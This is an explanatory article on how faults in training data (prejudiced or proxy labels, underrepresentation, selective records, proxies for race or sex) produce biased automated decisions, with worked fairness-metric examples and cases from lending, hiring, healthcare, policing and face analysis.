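# How curated or debiased training data affects bias in automated decisions

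## What is meant by biased data and biased decisions

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use computer models to help decide who receives a loan, an interview, a treatment or a visit from a fraud investigator. Most of these models are built with machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from records of past cases, called training data, instead of following a rule written by a person. If the records reflect past prejudice, leave people out or measure the wrong thing, the rule is likely to repeat the fault in new decisions. Many researchers have studied whether correcting the records also corrects the decisions.

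"Bias" has several meanings in that literature. Statisticians use it to mean systematic error, which consistently skews results in one direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a publication of the US standards agency NIST, contrasts this with random error, which balances out on average. US courts look for disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means that a person is treated worse than others in a similar situation because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts different treatment. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than another. Schwartz and colleagues note that regulators and courts have no uniform way of measuring either. In automated decision-making, data are usually called biased when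 a fault in them affects one group more than another, and decisions are called biased when errors or burdens fall unequally between groups.

### From past cases to a decision

A hypothetical lender has records of 20,000 past loans. Each record lists the borrower's income, existing debt, years in the current job and postcode. These are the features, the facts that the model may use as input. Each record also has a label, "defaulted" or "repaid", which is the answer the model learns to predict. The training program starts with arbitrary weights on the features. It uses them to make a prediction for every past borrower, compares the predictions with the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total error. It repeats these steps until the error stops falling, then keeps the final weights. The labels are the program's only evidence of what a bad borrower is like, so a wrong label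 counts as much as a right one.

The finished model gives a new applicant a score, say 0.35, which the lender reads as a 35 per cent chance of default. The lender then chooses a threshold for refusing loans, based on what mistakes cost. Suppose a borrower who repays brings in £300 and one who defaults costs £700. If the chance of default is p, the expected gain from approving the loan is 300(1 − p) − 700p, or 300 − 1,000p, which is positive only when p is below 0.30. So the lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.30, including this applicant. A lender with different costs would set a different threshold and could refuse far more or far fewer people using the same model.

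### Four faults in the data

Label bias means that labels systematically misstate what they are meant to record, to the disadvantage of one group. If the lender's staff recorded a default after one missed payment in some neighbourhoods and after three in others, the model would learn the difference in strictness as though it were a difference in risk. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) introduces faults into clean datasets to study their effects. It measures label bias as the share of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels switched to unfavourable.

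A group is underrepresented when its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the people the system will assess. If a group makes up a third of the lender's applicants but a twentieth of its past borrowers, mistakes about that group add little to the total error, so training adjusts the weights mostly to reduce mistakes about everyone else.

Selective labels are outcomes known only for people whom an earlier decision let through or singled out. A lender, for example, knows whether its past borrowers repaid but not whether the people it refused would have. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) also uses this example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same gap in bail decisions, where nobody can observe what a defendant detained before trial would have done if released.

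A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, from which one can guess a protected attribute. If the lender deletes race from its records, for example, postcode can still act as a proxy for it. To measure the strength of proxies, Ceccon and colleagues train a second model to guess the protected attribute from the remaining features and record how well it does. Even when the data in a proxy are correct, the model can use it to treat groups differently without any column that names them.

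### Measuring the gap between groups

Suppose the lender scores 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, using a threshold of 0.30 for both. Suppose also that it knows whether each applicant would have repaid a loan, which no real lender could know.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would have defaulted (true positive, TP) | 60 | 180 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false positive, FP) | 40 | 120 |
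| Approved, defaulted (false negative, FN) | 30 | 100 |
| Approved, repaid (true negative, TN) | 870 | 600 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

"Positive" only means that the model predicts the outcome in question, which for this lender is bad news. The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome, is 9 per cent in group A (60 + 30 out of 1,000) and 28 per cent in group B. Four measures come out of these counts:

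- The selection-rate gap is the difference between the groups in the share given a particular decision, (TP + FP) ÷ all. The lender refuses 10 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, a gap of 20 percentage points.
- The false positive rate is FP ÷ (FP + TN). Of the people who would have repaid, the lender refuses 40 out of 910 in group A, or 4.4 per cent, and 120 out of 720 in group B, or 16.7 per cent.
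- The false discovery rate is FP ÷ (FP + TP). Of the people the lender refuses, 40 out of 100 in group A would have repaid, and 120 out of 300 in group B. Both come to 40 per cent.
- The false positive share is FP ÷ all. Wrongly refused people make up 4 per cent of group A and 12 per cent of group B.

The lender and a creditworthy applicant from group B can make different, accurate claims about the same 2,000 decisions. The lender can cite the false discovery rate, because the same share of refusals is mistaken in both groups. The applicant can answer that creditworthy people in her group have a one in six chance of an unjustified refusal, nearly four times the chance in group A.

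Equalising selection rates, the most visible number, does not help much either. Suppose the lender refuses the 200 highest scorers in each group, and 80 of those in group A and 140 of those in group B would have defaulted. The false discovery rate is then 60 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B, and the false positive rate is 13.2 per cent and 8.3 per cent respectively. Creditworthy people in group A now bear the heavier burden, and some conflict of this kind is unavoidable for any imperfect model when base rates differ. In *Fairness and machine learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a less innocent case, in which a company hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The selection rates match, but the results of the careless hiring later look like poor performance by that group.

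*Bias and Fairness*, by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, uses an invented society to give an extreme example of fairness measures disagreeing. In it, 1 per cent of each group is wrongly in jail and 10 per cent of each group's prisoners are innocent (the false discovery rate), so the groups are equal on both measures. But one group has only ten innocent members, all of them in jail, so its false positive rate is 100 per cent, against 1.1 per cent in the other group. Measures also disagree in real systems, though less sharply. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* applied the same measures to the city's model and found that Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate and non-Dutch applicants on the false positive rate.

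The right measure depends partly on who gets hurt. Rodolfa and colleagues advise looking at false positives where the decision punishes people, as with jail, and at false negatives where it helps them, as with food aid, because the families harmed there are those the programme misses. They add that the false positive rate needs a trustworthy count of the people who do *not* have the outcome, so where the labels are doubtful, the false positive share may be the safer choice. Even then, somebody has to decide which of the flagged people were flagged wrongly. One must also decide whom to count as "all". *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) raises this question for hiring software, which could be tested on a company's own applicants or on everyone who seeks similar work.

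Selective labels limit which of these measures can be calculated. A real lender knows how many applicants it refused but not how many of them would have repaid, so it cannot fill in the two "refused" rows of the table separately. Of the four measures, it can calculate only the selection-rate gap, which needs no labels. A fraud office that investigates only the people it flags can calculate its false discovery rate but not its false positive rate. Testing only on past borrowers can miss a gap, since Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a gap of zero among accepted applicants does not guarantee a gap of zero among all applicants. Such tests can also overstate a model's accuracy. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation in which a test on accepted clients put the rate of bad loans at about 1.4 per cent, but about 21 per cent of the loans the same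 model approved from a representative set of new applicants were bad.

### Inconsistency and group bias

An applicant who is refused a loan may complain that somebody just like her got one, or that people from her group do worse than others. Newspapers and politicians tend to merge the two complaints, but each requires different evidence and often a different remedy.

Inconsistency means that the same or relevantly similar cases receive different decisions. The best-known formal statement is in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), which requires that any two people who are similar with respect to a task receive similar classifications. This assumes that someone can supply a measure of how similar two people are. Group bias is measured from totals like those in the table, so nobody can detect it from a single pair of files.

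Inconsistency and bias can occur separately. If the lender replaced its model with a lottery that refused one applicant in five, two identical files could get different decisions. Yet the refusal rate would be 20 per cent in both groups and so, on average, would the false positive rate. The model in the table always gives the same file the same score, but it refuses creditworthy people from group B at nearly four times the rate for group A. Sunstein (2022) makes this distinction in *Governing by Algorithm?*, where he credits algorithms in government with "no noise", meaning no unwanted variation between decisions, but only "potentially" with less bias. He warns that they can perpetuate discrimination if it has already affected their inputs or the outcome they predict.

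Automated decisions can still be noisy. A single fixed model gives the same output for the same input, but a developer usually has many models of similar quality to choose from, and their predictions differ for some people. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) reports tests on German credit data in which the prediction for certain applicants depended on which model the developer picked. Such applicants were more common in the under-represented group, so the inconsistency burdened that group more.

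Whether a decision is biased also depends on which cases count as "relevantly" similar. Suppose two applicants have the same income and debts but different postcodes, and the model scores them differently. The lender has treated unlike cases differently if postcode is a legitimate sign of risk, but has treated like cases differently if postcode only stands in for race. No calculation can settle which description is right. The formal definition relies on a given measure of similarity, and the two sides would disagree about that measure.

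A remedy for group bias can also create inconsistency. To refuse 200 people in each group, the lender needs a lower threshold for group A and a higher one for group B. An applicant who scores 0.35 may then get a loan if they are in group B but be refused if they are in group A. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) describes the same conflict in predicted university grades. Requiring identical distributions of predicted grades for male and female students can make the predictions differ for two students with similar test scores.

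### Curated data, debiased data and the places to intervene

Curated data are training data that someone has chosen, checked, filtered or collected to meet a stated standard. The lender might check every "defaulted" label against bank statements, or buy records from a credit union that serves more of group B. Debiased data are training data that someone has altered or reweighted to remove a measured link between a protected attribute and the label. If group B defaults more often in the lender's records, the lender could give group B's repaid loans more weight in training and its defaults less, until the weighted default rates of the two groups match.

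People use "curated" and "debiased" almost interchangeably, but curated data can keep a link between group and default that debiasing would remove. This happens when careful checking confirms that group B does default more often, perhaps because its members have lower incomes. Debiased data, meanwhile, may consist of labels that nobody has ever checked. Removing the link corrects a mistake if staff were too quick to write off one neighbourhood. If the link reflects real differences in income, removing it is a policy decision, which may well be justified but does not make the records more accurate. A lender can rarely tell from the records alone which case applies.

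The data are also only one of the places where a developer can act. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper behind a software toolkit for finding and reducing bias, divides the methods by what the developer is able to change:

- With access to the training data, the developer can correct the records before training ("pre-processing"). Reweighting belongs here.
- With control of the learning algorithm, the developer can change what training aims at ("in-processing"), for instance by adding a penalty whenever the false positive rates of the two groups drift apart.
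- With nothing but a finished model, the developer can still adjust its decisions ("post-processing"), as the lender did with separate thresholds.

Adjustments to decisions can be simple. Rodolfa and colleagues describe a project with room for 150 people. Among the 150 highest scorers, the false discovery rate differed greatly by age and race. Among the top 1,000, the differences were much smaller and the model was nearly as precise, which suggested that the 150 could be drawn at random from that larger set. This would reduce the gap between groups, but chance would decide which people with similar claims were selected.

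Researchers have worked most on the learning algorithm. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveys 341 publications, of which 212 cover methods that change the algorithm, 123 the data and 56 the decisions, with some in more than one category. Correcting the data is the least direct of the three approaches. A lender that changes its approval threshold can count the new refusals the same day, but one that corrects its records must retrain the model to find out whether the gap between the groups has changed.

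## Labels that record past prejudice or measure the wrong thing

A model learns to predict its labels, which may not be what its users want to know. Some labels are past human decisions, and a model trained on them learns to repeat those decisions, including any prejudice in them. Other labels are substitutes for something hard to measure, and record something easier to count, such as money spent or arrests made. Either way, the model can be biased even if every record is complete and accurate.

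### Copying past decisions

Suppose a lender trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions to approve or refuse applicants, instead of on whether borrowers repaid. Among applicants with the same income and debt, the officers approved 80 per cent of those from group A and 60 per cent of those from group B. The model fits these labels best by predicting the same two rates, but it can do so only if the data contain a proxy for the group, such as a name or postcode, as real data usually do. Without a proxy, it would have to predict the same rate for both groups (70 per cent, if they were equal in size), which would remove this part of the officers' prejudice from its predictions.

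An ordinary accuracy test will not expose the problem. Developers normally set some past cases aside and check the model's predictions against the labels. The same officers also produced those labels, so a model that marks down group B scores better than one that does not.

St George's Hospital Medical School in London automated its initial selection of applicants by imitating its staff's decisions, although a person and not a training algorithm worked out the rule. *A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), reports that Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, analysed how his colleagues chose candidates for interview and wrote a program to do the same. He modified it until, by 1979, its results had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings, which were in effect its labels. By 1982 the program did all the initial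 selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities then had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record.

A junior administrator, William Evans, raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, learned of the bias by accident two years later. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (2020), he recalls walking past an open door while Evans was processing applications. He asked Evans to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19, good enough for an interview. They then changed only the sex and race, to female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. Evans told him that the program weighed race much more heavily than sex.

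Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that dealt with breaches of Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of roughly 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin, according to Lowry and Macpherson. A minister told MPs that the school had accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures, as recorded in Hansard, the parliamentary record (*St. George's medical school*, 1988).

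The evidence that the program discriminated is very strong. Collier described the two scores from memory 34 years later, but an official inquiry reached the same conclusion and the school agreed. The evidence that the bias came from the panel's past decisions is also strong, since Franglen built the program to match them. That evidence is a little less exact because a program can agree with a panel on most candidates while giving race somewhat more or less weight than the panel did.

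The school had hoped that the program would also remove inconsistencies between members of staff. It probably did, but only by applying the same penalty to every woman and every applicant with a foreign-sounding name. The make-up of the student body would not have revealed the problem. About 12 per cent of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster, another London medical school. Nobody could interpret either figure without knowing who had applied, and the commission recommended adding a question about race to the national application form.

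Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the better-known but much less certain example of copying. Almost everything public about it comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters story based on five unnamed people familiar with the project. They said a team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men, and tracked some 50,000 terms. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

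By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool's ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Dastin does not describe the test that revealed this. According to the sources, the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club, and graduates of two all-women's colleges. One source added that it favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to ignore the offending terms, but could not be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

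Bias was not the only reason. The same sources said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were close to random. They also said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations.

Dastin never states what the label was, and the explanation for the penalty depends on it. A shortage of women among past applicants would not by itself teach a model to penalise the word "women's". If the label was "hired" and Amazon had hired men and women at the same rate, the word would not have helped predict who got the job. If Amazon had hired women less often than men with similar résumés, the model could have learned the penalty by copying those decisions. If the tool instead rated people by their resemblance to past applicants,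 the penalty could have come from the underrepresentation of women. The story is reasonable evidence that the training data produced the penalty, but weak evidence about how.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Labels can mislead even when they do not record one person's judgement of another. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

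The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's costs for the following year. Cost is the label, used as a stand-in for the need for care. Sicker patients generally cost more, but if one group receives less care for the same illness, its members cost less. The model correctly predicts the lower cost, and the hospital interprets the low score as a sign of good health.

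Obermeyer and colleagues used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital to compare the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the point at which the hospital automatically identified people for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

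The same software looked fair when judged on cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Both results hold because, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including transport, jobs and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors, but their data do not separate these.

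In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, which shows how large the disparity was. They tested the effect of a better label separately, by training three new models on the hospital's data. The models differed only in their labels, and none used race. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent, using records kept out of training.

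| Label used in training | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those it selected. The new model was about four percentage points worse at finding expensive patients and about four points better at finding sick ones. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on which of these groups the programme is meant to find.

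The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone who scored above the 55th percentile, which gave them a chance to correct the scores, but they changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Drawing patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent.

The software's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. With the new label, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

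This case offers the best evidence in this section that the data caused the bias. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label and held everything else constant, the result changed, and the manufacturer found the same pattern in a much larger population. But chronic conditions appear in the records only after a doctor diagnoses them, so the improved label may still understate the needs of people who see doctors less. All the tests also used past records, which can show who would have received a place but not whether their health would have improved.

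### When more information makes a score worse

Sometimes no better label is available. US courts use risk scores to help decide whether to detain people before trial, and they want to know who will commit another offence. Nobody has a record of every offence, so developers train the models on arrests or convictions. They also tend to include every feature they can get, assuming that a useful one will improve the predictions and a useless one will do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this assumption can fail when the label is biased.

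An invented example shows why. Northside and Southside have 1,000 residents each. In each, 200 residents commit an offence every year and 800 never do. Northside has many police officers, and every year they arrest 120 offenders and, by mistake, 80 other residents. Southside has few officers, and every year they arrest 40 offenders and, by mistake, 10 others. Each resident's chance of arrest is the same next year as this year.

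| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| People the police arrest this year | 200 | 50 |
| Of these, number who offend next year | 120 (60%) | 40 (80%) |
| Of these, number the police arrest again next year | 80 (40%) | 8 (16%) |

A model that uses only past arrests gives all 250 people the same risk of another arrest, about 35 per cent. If the model also uses neighbourhood, it gives people from Northside a risk of 40 per cent and people from Southside a risk of 16 per cent. These estimates predict arrests more accurately, as any test against the arrest records will confirm, but they rank the two groups in the wrong order for offending. A judge who relied on them would detain people from Northside and release people from Southside, who are more likely to offend. Police in Northside arrest so many people that an arrest there is weaker evidence of crime but a better sign of another arrest.

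Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, X the features already in the model and Z the extra feature. Suppose that, among people with the same X, Z is on average positively correlated with Y but negatively correlated with Y′, or the reverse. Then leaving Z out gives a smaller mean squared error in predicting Y, provided that Z enters the model's prediction linearly. If the label differs from the true outcome only by random, independent noise, the old advice still holds and more information generally helps.

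In practice, the correlation between Z and Y can't be measured directly because nobody has recorded Y. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, they had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later offending. Leaving out location improved the score if they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest record, those from heavily policed areas offended less. It made the score worse if they assumed that those people offended more and that the link was strong enough. Although the theorem is certain, applying it to a particular court's risk score requires an assumption about how Z relates to actual offending.

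The medical data allowed a better test, because they included health as well as cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used synthetic hospital records, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients, however many places the programme had. A hospital that has only cost to train on could therefore do better by using fewer features. To find out which features to drop, it could measure true need in a small sample of patients, even one too small to train a model on.

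### The Workday lawsuit

Employers now use screening software far more widely than when Amazon gave up on its tool, and a US court is considering whether Workday, one of the largest suppliers, can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and every employer rejected him, in some cases within hours. His résumé names Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race. They also allege that Workday trains its software on information about employers' existing workforces. If so, the software could copy past hiring in the way described above. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess qualifications, not protected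 characteristics.

The judge, Rita Lin, has rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but has let the plaintiffs argue disparate impact. In June 2026 she allowed most of their later additions to the case, including a claim that the software can screen out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. These rulings determine which arguments the plaintiffs may pursue, not whether the software discriminated against anyone.

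More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age, and in September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring the other claims as a class action. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the group suing over age. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features using different training data, and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on.

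Workday also points out that applicants describe the same rejection or silence at the 112 employers that used one of the features and at nearly 500 that did not. This comparison is weak because people who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly been rejected, so their accounts would be similar whether or not the software made a difference. A useful comparison would need results for all applicants, by group, at both sets of employers.

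The plaintiffs' evidence is also incomplete. Workday says that their expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Applicants also cannot change two entries, as Collier did, to see whether the score moves. The claim that biased training data led to these rejections is so far an allegation that has not been publicly tested. The hearing on March 9, 2027 will not settle it, because that hearing is about whether the applicants can sue as a group.

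## Missing groups, selective records and stand-ins for race or sex

A model can treat groups unequally even when every label it learns from is correct. This can happen when the training data underrepresents some groups, records outcomes only for selected people, or contains proxies for race or sex. Researchers who tested these faults found that some do less harm than people commonly assume, and that one can favour the group that suffered the original prejudice.

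### Groups the model has seldom seen

Suppose a lender has records of 200 borrowers who recently changed jobs, 190 from group A and 10 from group B. In group A, a job change often means someone lost their old job, and 40 per cent defaulted. Group B includes many seasonal workers who change jobs every year, and 10 per cent defaulted. A model that cannot distinguish the groups learns the overall rate, 77 defaults out of 200 or 38.5 per cent, and applies it to everyone. This is close to the actual rate for group A but nearly four times the actual rate for group B.

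If the records also identify the group, the model can estimate a separate rate for group B, but only from ten people. Even if the long-run rate is 10 per cent, there is about a one in three chance that none of the ten defaulted and a one in four chance that two or more did. Underrepresentation does little harm, however, if a job change carries the same risk of default in both groups, because what the model learns from group A is then also true of group B.

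Face analysis software is the best-known case of unequal errors. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify people in photographs as men or women. People with lighter skin made up 79.6 per cent of one existing set of test photographs and 86.2 per cent of another, so a product could do well on either while often misclassifying darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each person on a six-point scale of skin types, and the two halves of the scale formed the lighter and darker groups. The table gives the percentage of each group that the products misclassified in April and May 2017.

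| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A company that published only the last column could have claimed about 90 per cent accuracy. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the people in the test but more than 60 per cent of each product's errors.

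The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by testing the 437 South Africans separately, because their photographs had consistent lighting and poses. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker women in this group and nobody else.

The audit is strong evidence that the products performed poorly on darker women, but weaker evidence that underrepresentation was the cause, because none of the companies disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may correlate with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in that data. The Face++ results fit this suggestion, since if dark skin itself had caused the errors, the product would also have misclassified darker men.

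To establish the cause, researchers have to change the training data and hold everything else constant. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reports such a test for face detection, in which a model only has to find the faces in a picture. Leaving one ethnic group out of the training data generally had little effect on how well the model detected faces from that group or the others, but the model detected Black faces less well when it had trained without them. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) links such differences to how distinctly a model separates the groups in its internal representation of the data.

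### When an earlier decision creates the record

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that a model trained on prejudiced decisions can reverse the prejudice when that prejudice affects whose outcomes are known. This is an exception to the warning, often summed up as "bias in, bias out", that such models reproduce the prejudice. In their main example, police record whether a pedestrian was carrying contraband only if an officer searched that person.

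In their model, officers search a pedestrian when

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

The left side is the chance that the person is carrying contraband (Y), given facts that the police record, such as age and location (X), facts that only the officer sees, such as nervous behaviour (U), and race (R, which is 1 for the group that officers are biased against and 0 for the other). On the right, c is the cost of a search relative to the value of finding contraband. The bias term τ is the extra satisfaction that officers get from searching the disfavoured group, which lowers the suspicion they require before searching its members.

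In an invented example of the effect, groups A and B each have 1,000 pedestrians, all with the same recorded features. In each group, 40 per cent of the 200 people who behave very suspiciously carry contraband, as do 10 per cent of the 300 who behave slightly oddly and 2 per cent of the 500 who behave normally. That makes 120 carriers in each group, or 12 per cent. The cost of a search is 0.30, so officers search people in group A whose chance of carrying contraband is at least 30 per cent. The table shows group B with a bias term of 0.25 and with one of 0.30.

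| | Group A | Group B, bias of 0.25 | Group B, bias of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of contraband needed for a search | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| People searched | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| People found with contraband | 80 | 110 | 120 |
| Score from a model that predicts contraband, trained only on people searched | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| Score from a model that predicts the search itself | 20% | 50% | 100% |
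| Score from a model that predicts contraband, counting everyone unsearched as innocent | 8% | 11% | 12% |

If the model trains only on people whom officers searched, more prejudice against group B produces lower scores for group B. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". Officers search only the most suspicious people in group A, so the records make group A look more dangerous than it is. They search group B more freely, so its records give a more accurate picture of the group. If the model instead predicts whether someone will be searched, or treats every unsearched person as innocent, more prejudice produces higher scores for group B, as is commonly assumed.

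The proof of bias reversal depends on a simple property of averages. Among people of race r with the same recorded features, let μ be the average risk, and let U* be the amount by which an officer's private information raises or lowers one person's risk. The model trained on searches then learns

μ + E[U* | U* ≥ c − τr − μ]

The second term is the average of U* among people above a cut-off. More bias lowers the cut-off for the disfavoured group, which lets in people with smaller values of U*, so the average falls or stays the same. The other group's cut-off and scores don't change.

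A model with reversed bias is still unfair. Both groups in the example carry contraband at the same rate, but if police used the first model to search everyone scoring above 30 per cent, they would search all of group A and none of group B.

The same reasoning applies to hiring, except that prejudice in hiring produces fewer records of the disfavoured group. If a manager hires only exceptional candidates from group B, the employees from that group will be unusually productive, and a model that learns from employees' productivity will favour applicants from group B. If the manager accepts weaker candidates from group B, the model will disfavour that group, as in the earlier example of careless hiring from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. A model trained instead on the labels "hired" and "rejected" will learn to copy the manager's decisions.

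Bias reversal also requires several assumptions:

- Officers use relevant information that the records leave out. If they did not, the people they searched would be no more likely to carry contraband than unsearched people with the same recorded features.
- The outcomes are correct. An officer who plants evidence on people from one group, or ignores what he finds on people from another, creates label bias, which the model does not cover.
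- The officers' prejudice takes the form of a lower threshold. They may make random mistakes in judging risk, under certain conditions, but stereotypes that distort their estimates could lead to other results.
- The model can use race, or can recover it from other features. Otherwise more prejudice can move the gap between the groups in either direction.

Rambachan and Roth also tested the idea on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which include more than 350,000 searches of pedestrians between 2008 and 2013. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the private information. Using only stops that had led to a search, they estimated each person's chance of carrying contraband, then treated anyone below a threshold as if they had not been searched. They set the threshold lower for Black pedestrians than for White ones, by varying amounts, and trained new models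 on what remained. As the gap between the thresholds grew, models trained only on searches placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while models trained with either of the other two labels placed more there.

This confirms that the mechanism works with realistic features. It cannot show how much reversal would occur in a model trained on the original records, because nobody knows what people were carrying if officers did not search them.

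### Patients nobody tested

Medical researchers often do something similar to counting unsearched people as innocent. They label a patient as having an illness if a test found it and as healthy otherwise, even if no doctor ordered the test. Many models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, learn from these labels. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, call it "disparate censorship" when doctors test one group of patients at a different rate from another, so that more of the true outcomes are missing for one of them.

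Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in each group have an infection, and doctors test 80 of the infected patients in group A and 50 of those in group B. If untested patients are labelled as uninfected, the recorded infection rates will be 8 per cent for group A and 5 per cent for group B. A model that can tell the groups apart may learn that group B is at lower risk, and doctors who rely on it will then order even fewer tests for group B. The same labelling makes a group that police search too often look guilty, whereas in medicine it harms the under-tested group, whose members look healthy and may miss treatment.

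Uneven testing can leave a model equally accurate for both groups. Chang and colleagues compared groups by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They prove that AUC should be the same for both groups if the groups have the same mix of features and the same risk for any given features. The model cannot tell such groups apart, so missed diagnoses in one group lower its risk scores for both.

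If one group is sicker, the effect of testing one group less depends on which group it is. In simulations, the gap in AUC grew as doctors tested less of the higher-risk group, which has more cases to miss. When they tested less of the lower-risk group, the gap never exceeded 0.01. A gap can also arise when an illness has different signs in each group, as heart attacks can in women and men, and doctors' reasons for testing don't match those signs.

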